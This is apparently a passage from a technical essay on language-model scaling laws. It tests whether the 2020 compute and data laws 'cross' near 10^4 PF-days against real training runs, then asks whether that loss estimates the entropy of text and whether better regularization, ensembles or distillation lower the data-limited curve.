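C* is about 10^4 PF-days, or 8.64 × 10^23 operations. The table compares actual runs with it. The fifth column shows the number of tokens each run processed divided by the number the 2020 rule gives for the same compute, assuming training at the critical batch size. The last two columns show the 2020 laws' predictions for each run, assuming all of its compute was used efficiently and all of its tokens were distinct.

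| Model | Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens processed | Multiple of the 2020 rule | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.6 × 10^3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Gopher | 6.7 × 10^3 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Chinchilla | 6.7 × 10^3 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 7 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 9.9 × 10^3 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.2 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
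| PaLM | 2.9 × 10^4 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.6 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| PaLM 2 (leaked figures) | 8.5 × 10^4 | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 9 | 1.51 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.4 × 10^5 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 25 | 1.39 | 1.13 |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives PaLM's compute as 2.53 × 10^24 operations, about eight times GPT-3's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and dividing that by six times the parameter count gives the 15.6 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size, data or compute. The research group Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's compute at 2 × 10^25 operations, or 2.3 × 10^5 PF-days. Developers of the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026 have generally kept these figures secret too, so outsiders can't compare those runs with the 2020 rule.

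A run reaches the crossing when the compute law's prediction falls to the data law's limit. The gap between the two narrowed from 0.12 nats for GPT-3 to 0.07 for Gopher and 0.03 for Megatron-Turing NLG, then widened to 0.09 for PaLM and 0.26 for Llama 3.1. Developers have therefore moved away from the crossing since Megatron-Turing NLG, although their compute has grown more than fortyfold.

PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 300 billion given by the compute-optimal rule. The 2020 joint formula, which Finnveden had used for forecasting, gives about 720 billion tokens for one-epoch training of a model of PaLM's size. PaLM therefore had about as much text as people who expected a reallocation at the crossing would have advised, whether or not Google intended this.

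### Megatron-Turing NLG at the crossing

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes the run in enough detail to place it more precisely. The developers blended 15 collections of text. They went through a collection of web pages linked from Reddit 3.6 times and Wikipedia 3.2 times, but used only half of their newest Common Crawl pages. The text they used at least once adds up to about 200 billion distinct tokens, out of 270 billion processed. For that many distinct tokens, the data law's limit is 1.70 nats.

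The compute also needs a correction for batch size. The final batches held 1,920 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 3.9 million tokens, while the 2020 formula gives a critical batch size of about 17 million tokens at a loss of 1.7 nats. By that formula, the run wasted about a fifth of its compute, and the remaining 8,000 PF-days should have given a loss of 1.70 nats. After both corrections, the two laws predict the same loss for the run, which places it at the crossing.

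The developers measured a validation loss of 1.85 nats, while the refitted 2022 formula gives 1.99 nats for a model with the same number of parameters and tokens. This difference doesn't show that the model left the trend, because the developers measured the loss on their own mixture of text. The predictions of the two sets of laws differ by 0.3 nats, probably in large part because the text and tokenizers differ, and a bend near the crossing would be much smaller than that. To detect a bend, the developers would have needed a series of smaller models trained and tested on the same text, but the published loss curve covers only the largest model.

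The two laws give the same loss at the crossing, so even a perfectly comparable measurement there could not have shown which law fails. Finding that out would require a run well beyond the crossing.

Megatron-Turing NLG improved only slightly on GPT-3 on some benchmarks, though it had three times the parameters and used 2.7 times the compute. Without worked examples, its accuracy was 76.6% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.2%. The gain was much larger on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 60.5% to 78.2%. Transformers had not reached their maximum performance, however. Two months later, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks, with about two thirds of the compute and five times the tokens.

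### A bend below the crossing

Hoffmann and colleagues saw the loss depart from a straight line, but at much smaller scales. In an appendix, they plotted the lowest loss reached at each compute budget and fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and final thirds of the points. The curve bent, so extrapolating from very small models gave different predictions from extrapolating from larger ones. They left the bend out of their analysis but remarked that it might make even smaller models optimal at large budgets.

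Nostalgebraist suspected that this was the predicted transition from the compute law to the data law. In this account, as in the one-epoch hypothesis, large enough models no longer gain from learning faster. Adding parameters still lowers their final loss, but the loss falls more slowly with compute.

The position of the bend counts against this interpretation. The models in the plot had at most about 10 billion parameters, and the DeepMind group used no more than 500 billion tokens, so the points can't extend beyond about 350 PF-days, roughly a thirtieth of C*. C* is so uncertain that an early transition is possible, but the way the group divided compute between model size and data is a bigger problem for this interpretation. The group chose the best number of tokens at each budget, and that number grew as C^0.5. At that rate of growth, the loss predicted by the 2020 data law falls as C^-0.0475,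 compared with C^-0.050 for the compute law. Moving from one law to the other would change the slope by only 5%, so the curve would look almost straight.

Nostalgebraist partly answered this by suggesting that the true data law might be flatter than the published one. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann's group criticized would also have raised the losses of models trained on small datasets, whose training stopped early, and so made the data law look too steep. The argument is plausible, and a flatter law would also move the crossing. If the exponent were 0.085 instead of 0.095, with the loss at 20 billion tokens unchanged, the curves would cross at about 4,400 PF-days instead of 11,000. But even an exponent of 0.085 gives a slope of 0.0425 under the DeepMind allocation, which is too close to 0.050 for the loss curve to bend much.

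A constant term explains the curvature more simply. In the refitted 2022 formula, the loss above the floor of 1.817 nats falls as C^-0.178. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals 0.178 times the share of the loss that lies above the floor. This share shrinks as the loss falls, so the slope does too:

| Compute (PF-days) | Loss at the best allocation | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
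| 0.01 | 3.53 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 0.013 |

At 1 PF-day, near the top of the 2020 range, the exponent is almost the same as in the 2020 compute law. Extending that slope in a straight line to 10^4 PF-days would give a loss of 1.59 nats, 0.37 below the formula's value. The loss would thus have gradually left the straight line long before the crossing.

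Measurements on other models also favour including a constant in the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted loss against size for six models from the open Pythia family, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the constant includes the loss due to limited data as well as the floor.

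The errors in the 2020 measurements are less likely to have caused the DeepMind bend, because Hoffmann's group counted the embeddings in both parameters and compute and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Poorly tuned small models could still have contributed by raising the loss at low budgets and making that end of the curve too steep. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, though it advises care in extrapolating them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their formula, even with its constant, fitted runs below about 12 PF-days less well than larger runs. This might point to a tuning problem, but the evidence is weak because it came from the fit that stopped too early.

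The GPT-3 results seem to contradict the constant. Loss followed a nearly straight line up to 3,640 PF-days, with an exponent of 0.048, while the refitted formula gives an average exponent of only 0.031 between 1 PF-day and that budget. The learning-rate schedule may account for some of the difference. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so the points at low budgets come from partway through long runs, when a high learning rate keeps the loss up. Higher loss at the low-budget end makes a flattening curve look steeper and straighter. OpenAI also used different text, and if the floor for that text is lower, the curve should bend later.

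Researchers still fit straight lines over short ranges. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, fits one between 10^18 and 10^20 operations and notes, citing the DeepMind appendix, that the result depends on the range.

### Forecasts of loss beyond the crossing

The best evidence on what happened past C* comes from GPT-4. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from smaller models trained in the same way, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. The fitted law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, predicted the final loss very accurately. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest model in the fit used about 23 PF-days and GPT-4 used 23 times C*, so OpenAI's extrapolation spanned the predicted crossing.

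This result is hard to reconcile with a general breakdown of scaling near 10^4 PF-days. But it doesn't support the 2020 compute law, because OpenAI had added the constant that the law lacked. It also doesn't test the data law, since OpenAI didn't disclose how many tokens it trained GPT-4 on. Moreover, OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that the model had not trained on, and code may have a different floor and slope from ordinary text.

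A single accurate prediction is also less informative than a series of them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a changing slope or floor appears as a trend in the fit's errors, and that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. OpenAI's plot has many small models but only one large one, so a small departure from the trend could begin in the gap between them without being obvious.

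Meta made two extrapolations for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 0.07 to 116 PF-days. Meta fitted the optimal number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, with C in operations, using the best model at each budget. It reports that extending this fit to 3.8 × 10^25 operations gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, although the rounded coefficients in the paper give only about 10 trillion tokens. The fit describes how to divide compute between parameters and tokens and does not directly predict loss.

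The second extrapolation does concern a kind of loss, the negative log-probability of correct benchmark answers. Meta fitted a linear relation between this loss and training compute, using only the small models, and mentions no constant term. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to the data. The forecast slightly underestimated the largest model's final accuracy, whereas it should have been too high if the loss had flattened unexpectedly after 10^4 PF-days. The test is indirect, because an error in one step could cancel an error in the other, and loss on a benchmark's answers need not follow the same curve as loss on general text.

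The open suites published since then don't reach the crossing. The two sets of runs in *Skaling* (2026) stop at or below 116 PF-days. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, went further with its Delphi models. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered a forecast in advance for the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. But the run took only about 1,160 PF-days, a ninth of C*.

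*Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasting methods on seven larger Delphi runs that had been held back from the fits. Marin's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while the standard 2022 formula, fitted to 81 smaller runs, was off by 0.149 nats. At 10^5 PF-days under the 2020 allocation, the compute law and the data law differ by only 0.09 nats, so an ordinary extrapolation error could look like a break at the crossing or hide one, even when the formula includes a constant.

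The broadest recent comparison, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), measured the loss of 77 public models on web text from August 2026 and plotted it against model size. It fitted a power law plus a constant to each of several model families, with the constant, or loss floor, set at 0.317 nats per byte for all of them. The fitted exponents for the public families ranged from 0.19 to 0.31, far above the 0.076 of the 2020 law for parameters, as one would expect after subtracting a floor. These fits can't locate a bend in loss against compute, because models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training.

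### Finnveden's checks against benchmarks

Finnveden's 2020 forecast assumed that the one-epoch law would replace the compute law at the crossing, and PaLM made it possible to test this. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden found that PaLM's average benchmark score was right on the trend fitted to the GPT-3 models. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and below it on question answering and sentence completion. Finnveden did not rely much on the average, which depended on an arbitrary weighting of the benchmarks. Finnveden also thought PaLM's performance looked somewhat below the trend after accounting for two years of better methods, which should have helped it.

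Google had not reported a loss for PaLM that could be compared with GPT-3's, so Finnveden inferred one from PaLM's size and data using the 2020 laws. The joint formula gives 1.52 nats. The check therefore assumed the scaling law it was meant to test. It could still have revealed a serious failure, because if the true loss had stayed near 1.7 nats, PaLM's benchmark scores should have been well below those expected at 1.52. They were not, which is modest evidence against a ceiling at the crossing.

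In the comments on the post, a reader overlaid the DeepMind graphs and estimated that the new allocation would need 10^25 operations to match what the old one achieved with 10^27. Finnveden replied that this ignored the contradiction between the 2020 laws, which the forecast had already allowed for by making data grow faster. The refitted 2022 formula gives a saving of about 40 times at that scale, rather than the reader's 100. The saving would be even smaller relative to Finnveden's forecast.

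In 2023, Finnveden repeated the exercise with PaLM 2 and GPT-4, using the 2022 formula to estimate the loss. PaLM 2's parameter and token counts came from a press leak. Because it was uncertain how efficiently Google had used its compute, Finnveden considered values from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and the average score was consistent with a value between them. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original forecast. GPT-4 did better than expected on one, worse on two and about as expected on the fourth. Its average was on the trend, though Finnveden had expected improved methods to put it higher.

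The horizontal axis still depended partly on the 2020 laws, because Finnveden used them to convert the GPT-3 models' reported losses into parameters and tokens before applying the 2022 formula. Since the two curves can't cross in that formula, these results provide little evidence about the crossing. But they show that benchmark performance kept rising roughly as Finnveden had extrapolated, at more than 20 times C* if the estimate for GPT-4 is right.

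### The run that would test the prediction

A direct test of the 2020 prediction would require following the 2020 rule well past the crossing. No developer in the table did this, and no other published run seems to have done it either. Megatron-Turing NLG was close to the rule but didn't reach the crossing. PaLM went past the crossing but used 2.6 times as many tokens as the rule prescribed. After Hoffmann's group published its results, developers had good reason to use even more text.

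Some models had passed a trillion parameters by 2022, including two that Hoffmann and colleagues mention, Google's Switch Transformer (1.7 trillion) and GLaM (1.2 trillion). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 2020 laws describe models that use all of them, so a mixture-of-experts model with more than N* parameters in total hasn't necessarily reached the crossing.

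Following the rule with PaLM's budget would not have shown whether the compute law fails either. Google would have trained a model of about 1.4 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and both laws would have predicted a loss of about 1.64 nats. With the budget of Llama 3.1, the rule gives a model of 10 trillion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens. The compute law predicts a loss of 1.44 nats for this model, while the data law predicts at least 1.53. The difference of 0.09 nats is several times the variation between random seeds, so the run could show whether the compute law had failed, provided that the researchers used the same text and tokenizer as in 2020 or refitted both laws on the new text.

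Such a run would use a great deal of compute to produce a mediocre model. According to the refitted 2022 formula, developers could reach the same loss with about a twelfth of the compute by training a smaller model on more text.

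## Did the crossing reveal the entropy of text?

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models reach a ceiling at the crossing because they have extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, the loss at the crossing, L*, is a rough estimate of the entropy of text, about 1.7 nats per token.

A model's average loss is the entropy of the text, which even a perfect predictor can't avoid, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This penalty is never negative, so an average loss clearly below 1.7 nats on new text of the kind used in 2020 would refute the conjecture.

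### An intersection is not a floor

Both 2020 lines are still sloping downwards where they meet, so their intersection doesn't mark the lowest possible loss. L* is the lowest loss the data law allows with about 2 × 10^11 tokens, whereas the entropy is the loss that would remain after training on unlimited text. Under the same law, the 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind used for Chinchilla would allow a lower loss of 1.41 nats.

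L* also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data, which can't affect the entropy of text. Keeping both 2020 loss laws but switching to the 2022 allocation moves the crossing from 1.67 nats to 0.04 nats.

GPT-3 provides another test of the conjecture. Suppose the entropy is 1.67 nats and the loss approaches it as a power law. Such a curve, matched to the 2020 compute law at 0.01 and 1 PF-day, gives a loss of about 2.06 nats at GPT-3's budget. The trend fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The difference is far larger than the roughly 2% that the change in text and passage length could explain. The conjecture could hold only if the loss fell along a nearly straight line almost to 1.67 nats and then abruptly stopped falling.

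### What random tokens would change

Kaplan and colleagues' thought experiment with random tokens doesn't support the conjecture either. Suppose we add 32 tokens, drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary of 50,257, to each passage of 1,024 tokens. The lowest possible average loss on a random token is 10.8 nats, so a model's average loss changes from L to 0.97L + 0.33. C* stays the same, but L* rises from 1.67 to 1.95 nats.

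Adding noise raises the entropy of the text and every point on the curves according to the same formula, so the rise in L* doesn't show that L* estimates the entropy. The loss at 1 PF-day also rises, from 2.66 to 2.91 nats, and it isn't an estimate of the entropy. If the original entropy were 1 nat, it would become 1.30, still far below the new L*. C* stays the same however much noise we add, so we can't use it to work out how much of the loss is noise.

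The researchers used the experiment mainly to argue that a model's distance from the noise floor matters more than its total loss, and that C* might be meaningful even if the loss levels off earlier. Results from image models support the first point. Henighan and colleagues found that models with more than 10^7 parameters were close to the estimated noise floor for predicting 32 × 32 images. But when they then trained these models to classify images, the error rate kept falling as a power law with model size.

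### From nats per token to bits per character

To compare L* with other estimates, we need a unit that doesn't depend on the length of a token. In bits, 1.7 nats per token is 2.45. WebText2 has 4.3 characters per token, which gives

2.45 / 4.3 = 0.57 bits per character

The alternative fits that put L* anywhere from 1.42 to 1.91 nats give 0.48 to 0.64 bits per character.

The same loss per token can correspond to very different losses per byte under different tokenizers. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to build compact language models, reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 entries and 3.7 for one of 8,192. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character. A loss of 1.7 nats per token would be 1.02 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary and 0.66 with the larger. Three current tokenizers compared in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) produce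 4.43 to 4.68 bytes per token on English web text, so the same loss would be 0.52 to 0.55 bits per byte.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that the tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and how well the model predicts those tokens. The entropy of the text doesn't depend on the tokenizer, because a reversible tokenizer neither adds nor removes information, but a model's measured loss per byte may be partly a result of its tokenizer.

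Changing the units also cannot correct for differences in the text. A collection of poems and a collection of web pages have different entropies, and neither is the entropy of "natural language" in general.

### The near match with 1.69

DeepMind's original loss formula, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, gave an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token. This is almost the same as L*, but the match is probably a coincidence. The fit stopped too early, and the corrected fit gives 1.82, about 7% above L*. The two groups also used different text and tokenizers. If DeepMind's tokenizer averaged 4.0 characters per token, 1.82 nats would be 0.66 bits per character, and if it averaged 4.7, they would be 0.56. Differences of this size between tokenizers and collections of text are ordinary, so a match in nats per token is weak confirmation of L*.

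The two numbers also measure different things, since the DeepMind constant is a fitted lower limit on the loss, while L* is only the loss at which two curves without such a limit meet.

Even a well-fitted constant is only weak evidence about the entropy of text. Henighan and colleagues, who proposed interpreting the constant as entropy, had to assume that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data could model the text exactly. If it can't, the constant also includes the loss from whatever the model can never learn. In their mathematics experiments, for example, each question completely determines its answer, so the answer has zero entropy. Yet on tests that included problems harder than those in training, the constant was 0.28 nats per token when they fitted loss against model size and 0.14 when they fitted it against compute. They expected some loss to remain on the harder problems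 because the models had to extrapolate.

A fitted curve can also include a constant when the loss has no floor in theory. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that compress a language model's internal activations and then reconstruct them. A large enough network could reconstruct them perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but their formula fitted substantially worse without it. They suspect that some components of the activations have little structure and that their reconstruction improves very slowly with scale. On random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 on real activations. Over a limited range of scales, error that falls so slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant. Text could contain similar components, such as rare facts that only a far larger model would learn, and the loss from them would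 be included in the fitted estimate of entropy.

The floor is also hard to estimate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* notes that plotting the loss above the floor as a straight line requires an extremely accurate value for the floor, which is often unavailable until the whole curve has been fitted. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a shared floor of 0.46 bits per byte on recent web text, but anything from 0.38 to 0.51 was statistically acceptable. They had to cut off the top of this range because one model had already reached a loss of 0.48.

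Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite an older fit for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, that put the loss floor at 0.63 bits per byte. In their own measurements, two models have a lower loss than that, the better of them 0.60, so the fitted floor isn't the entropy of those pages.

### Direct estimates of entropy

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by counting how many guesses people needed to find the next character of a text. Fewer guesses meant the text was more predictable. He arrived at about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. At 4.3 characters per token, 1 bit per character is about 3 nats per token, well above GPT-2's loss of 2.3 nats. The comparison is loose, since Shannon's alphabet had no capitals, digits or punctuation, but it suggests that language models were below Shannon's figure before anyone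 predicted the crossing.

Recent estimates vary with the kind of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 925 stories posted to Reddit. At their figure of 3 to 4 characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate and far above the converted L*. They also found lower entropy rates for children's stories and higher ones for poetry.

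*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimated 0.77 bits per character for English books without using a language model. Its method counts which symbols follow each recurring string of characters and groups strings with similar continuations. The estimate is rough and is again for a 27-symbol alphabet. Because the method relies on recurring strings, it will miss much of what a reader could infer from the meaning.

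Text may not have a single entropy, because the entropy of the next character depends on how much preceding text the predictor can use. Shannon thought the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek tested this in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), using four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On C4, the loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context.

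The models might have caused this pattern, so Scheibner and colleagues also looked for it directly in the text. They found weak but significant correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. Their results are consistent with an older conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though it falls much more slowly than the original version of the conjecture predicted. In poems, the entropy per character seemed to level off. The researchers could not tell whether differences like this came from the texts or from the models' training data.

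Even in a perfect version of the 2020 experiment, L* would have measured something narrower than the entropy of language. The 2020 models read at most 1,024 tokens, or about 4,400 characters, and their reported loss is an average over all positions in the passage, including the first few, which have hardly any context. A predictor with access to more of the document would have a lower minimum loss.

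Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use the rate at which entropy falls with longer context and the rate at which correlations between tokens fade with distance to predict how fast the loss falls as the training set grows. Their predictions closely match experiments on two collections of text. If they are right, the slope of L(D) reflects these properties of language, and we can infer little from a straight stretch of the curve about where it ends.

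### Have models gone below L*?

They have on some web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested public models on 96 English passages from pages collected in August 2026, and most of the same models on 96 passages from C4. The table gives some of the results in bits per byte, to compare with the converted L* of 0.57.

| Model | Web text, August 2026 | C4, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.48 | not measured |
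| Kimi-K2 | 0.49 | not measured |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Four of these models have a loss below L* on the recent text, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 16% below it. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, since Kimi-K2, for instance, came out in 2025, before the pages were collected. New pages can still contain old quotations and standard phrases, however.

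The test was slightly easier than the one in 2020. The context was up to 1,024 tokens, as in 2020, but the researchers didn't score the first 64, which are the hardest to predict. If the loss on each of those tokens is 1 nat higher than on the rest, including them would add only about 0.02 bits per character, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss would still be well below 0.57.

The choice of text is a more serious problem. No model in the table is below L* on C4, and the three models tested on both collections do worse on C4 than on the other collection by 0.09 to 0.12 bits per byte, which is at least as large as the best model's margin below L*. Recent pages may also be easier to predict because language models wrote some of them. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* puts the entropy of GPT-5's prose at 0.74 bits per character and that of human prose at 0.77, a difference too small to account for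 the gap between the two collections.

Neither collection matches WebText2, whose newest links date from 2018. C4 is closer in date, but it went through different filters. The fairest test would run current models on the WebText2 test set, after checking that they hadn't trained on those pages. Without that test, the results on recent text are evidence against L* as a general floor for English web text, but they don't prove that the entropy of WebText2 is below 1.7 nats per token.

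The lowest loss reached so far is probably lower than the table shows. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's newer model has fewer bits per byte than V4-Pro on all of its internal held-out test sets, but results on internal sets can't be compared with L*. The report also notes that outsiders can't measure this loss for models available only through an online interface, including the strongest closed ones.

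## Is the data-limited curve a fixed floor?

The 2020 contradiction depends on treating L(D) as a limit that no model can beat. But Kaplan and colleagues measured L(D) with a single model shape and 10% dropout that they did not tune, so the curve shows only what one recipe achieved. Its losses are upper bounds on the true limit, and we can't tell from them how much lower that limit is, if at all.

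"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warns that better regularization (methods that discourage memorization) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the text) could change the curve, and its results give a reason to expect improvements. Because Kaplan et al. stopped every run early, they expected a larger model to do better than a smaller one on the same data. On small subsets, however, the loss stopped improving as the models grew, and the models began to overfit. This suggests that the training method was probably not getting everything it could out of the text.

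### What repeated text is worth

The 2020 recipe repeated its text for as long as this helped, so L(D) depends on how much a model gains from each repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this with more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some trained for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the form of the 2022 loss formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number of fresh tokens:

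D_eff = D + D × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, D_eff is close to D × (1 + R), so a repeated token is worth almost as much as a fresh one. Each further repetition adds less. By this formula, training for four epochs is worth as much as having 3.7 times as much distinct text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times as much.

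Repeating data for a few epochs raises loss only slightly compared with training on new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. With 100 million distinct tokens, the best runs used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the one-pass optimum. Their loss was less than half that of the one-pass run, but they used about 7,000 times as much compute.

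The formula has its own data limit, because repetition can't add more than 15 times the original text. But it can't describe runs that repetition harms. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and found that the formula greatly underestimated the loss of runs that overfitted, such as those with 44 epochs.

Chai and Xiong found that repeating data often does harm. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. No formula based on effective data can produce that result. They got a better fit by adding a penalty to the 2022 formula that grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the number of distinct tokens per parameter. The revised formula's typical error was 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data form. For 500 million distinct tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and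 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, a larger model or more epochs would raise the loss.

The data-limited curve may not be a hard limit, because Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout. They also showed that the order of repetition affects the loss, so a curve that depends on D alone is incomplete. With the same model size, distinct tokens and number of epochs, going through one piece of the dataset several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

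### A lower curve from the same tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go when text is fixed and compute is unlimited, which is essentially the definition of L(D). Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text.

The first experiments used a standard recipe that tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each model size but left weight decay at the usual 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorize individual passages. With this recipe, the best loss was 3.75 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

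The researchers then tuned the weight decay too. The best value was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Now every increase in model size lowered the loss, even at 140 times the size that the 2022 rule gives for so little text. The results followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. As N grows without limit, the second term disappears and leaves an asymptote of 3.43 nats. The extrapolation is short, since by this formula the largest model is less than 0.04 nats above the asymptote.

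The asymptote of 3.43 is one point on a data-limited curve. It is the loss that remains at D = 200 million when the number of epochs is optimal and a larger model no longer helps. Repeating the procedure with other amounts of text gives more points, and the curve through them is L(D) for this recipe. Unlike the irreducible loss in the 2022 formula, the asymptote would fall with more text.

An ensemble of models can make better use of the tokens than a single large model. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the data, then averaged their outputs. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to get below the 3.43 asymptote. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text. Large ensembles did best when each member overfit a little, with about twice the epochs and half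 the weight decay. Extrapolating both the number of models and their size to infinity gave a loss of 3.17 nats.

To express these gains in tokens, the researchers measured the standard recipe's best loss at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 million tokens and fitted a curve. They then used the curve to estimate how much text the standard recipe would need to match each improved loss.

| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Limit on the loss (nats) | Data saving at that limit | Data saving of the best trained model or ensemble |
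|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Tuned ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The 5.17-fold saving is extrapolated in both the number of models and their size, whereas the 3.75-fold saving comes from an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Even the smaller saving shows that the standard recipe's curve was well above the true limit.

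Distillation can transfer most of an ensemble's gain to a single small model. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 nats and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original tokens. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters. The generated text added no outside data, because the ensemble had trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

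The saving may also be useful in practice. On mathematical text, an ensemble trained further on 4 billion tokens had a higher average score on three tests than a single model trained on the full 73 billion. But part of that gain came from a smaller batch size, which the 73-billion-token run didn't use.

Later work has continued to try to improve L(D). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also holds the distinct text fixed, leaves compute unbounded and looks for better regularization. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) evaluates another use for spare compute, an extra stage of training before the model sees natural language.

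The best way to use compute on scarce text also depends on the training recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues found that epochs should grow slightly faster than parameters, whereas Chai and Xiong found that both should grow at about the same rate until the loss stops improving. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends larger models and fewer epochs at high compute, and reports that strong weight decay makes the best model size larger still. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that large models became useful only with higher weight decay.

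### Moving the 2020 crossing

Suppose that better training makes any set of distinct tokens worth five times as many under the 2020 data law. The factor of five comes from experiments with at most 1.6 billion tokens, and this example assumes that it holds at every scale. The data law becomes

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / 5D)^0.095

The new limit is lower than the old one by a factor of 5^0.095, or 1.165, at every D. With the 2020 allocation, the data limit changes from 2.12 × C^-0.0257 to 1.82 × C^-0.0257. If the new methods don't help one-pass runs, the compute law stays at 2.66 × C^-0.050. The two are equal when

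C^0.0243 = 2.66 / 1.82 = 1.46

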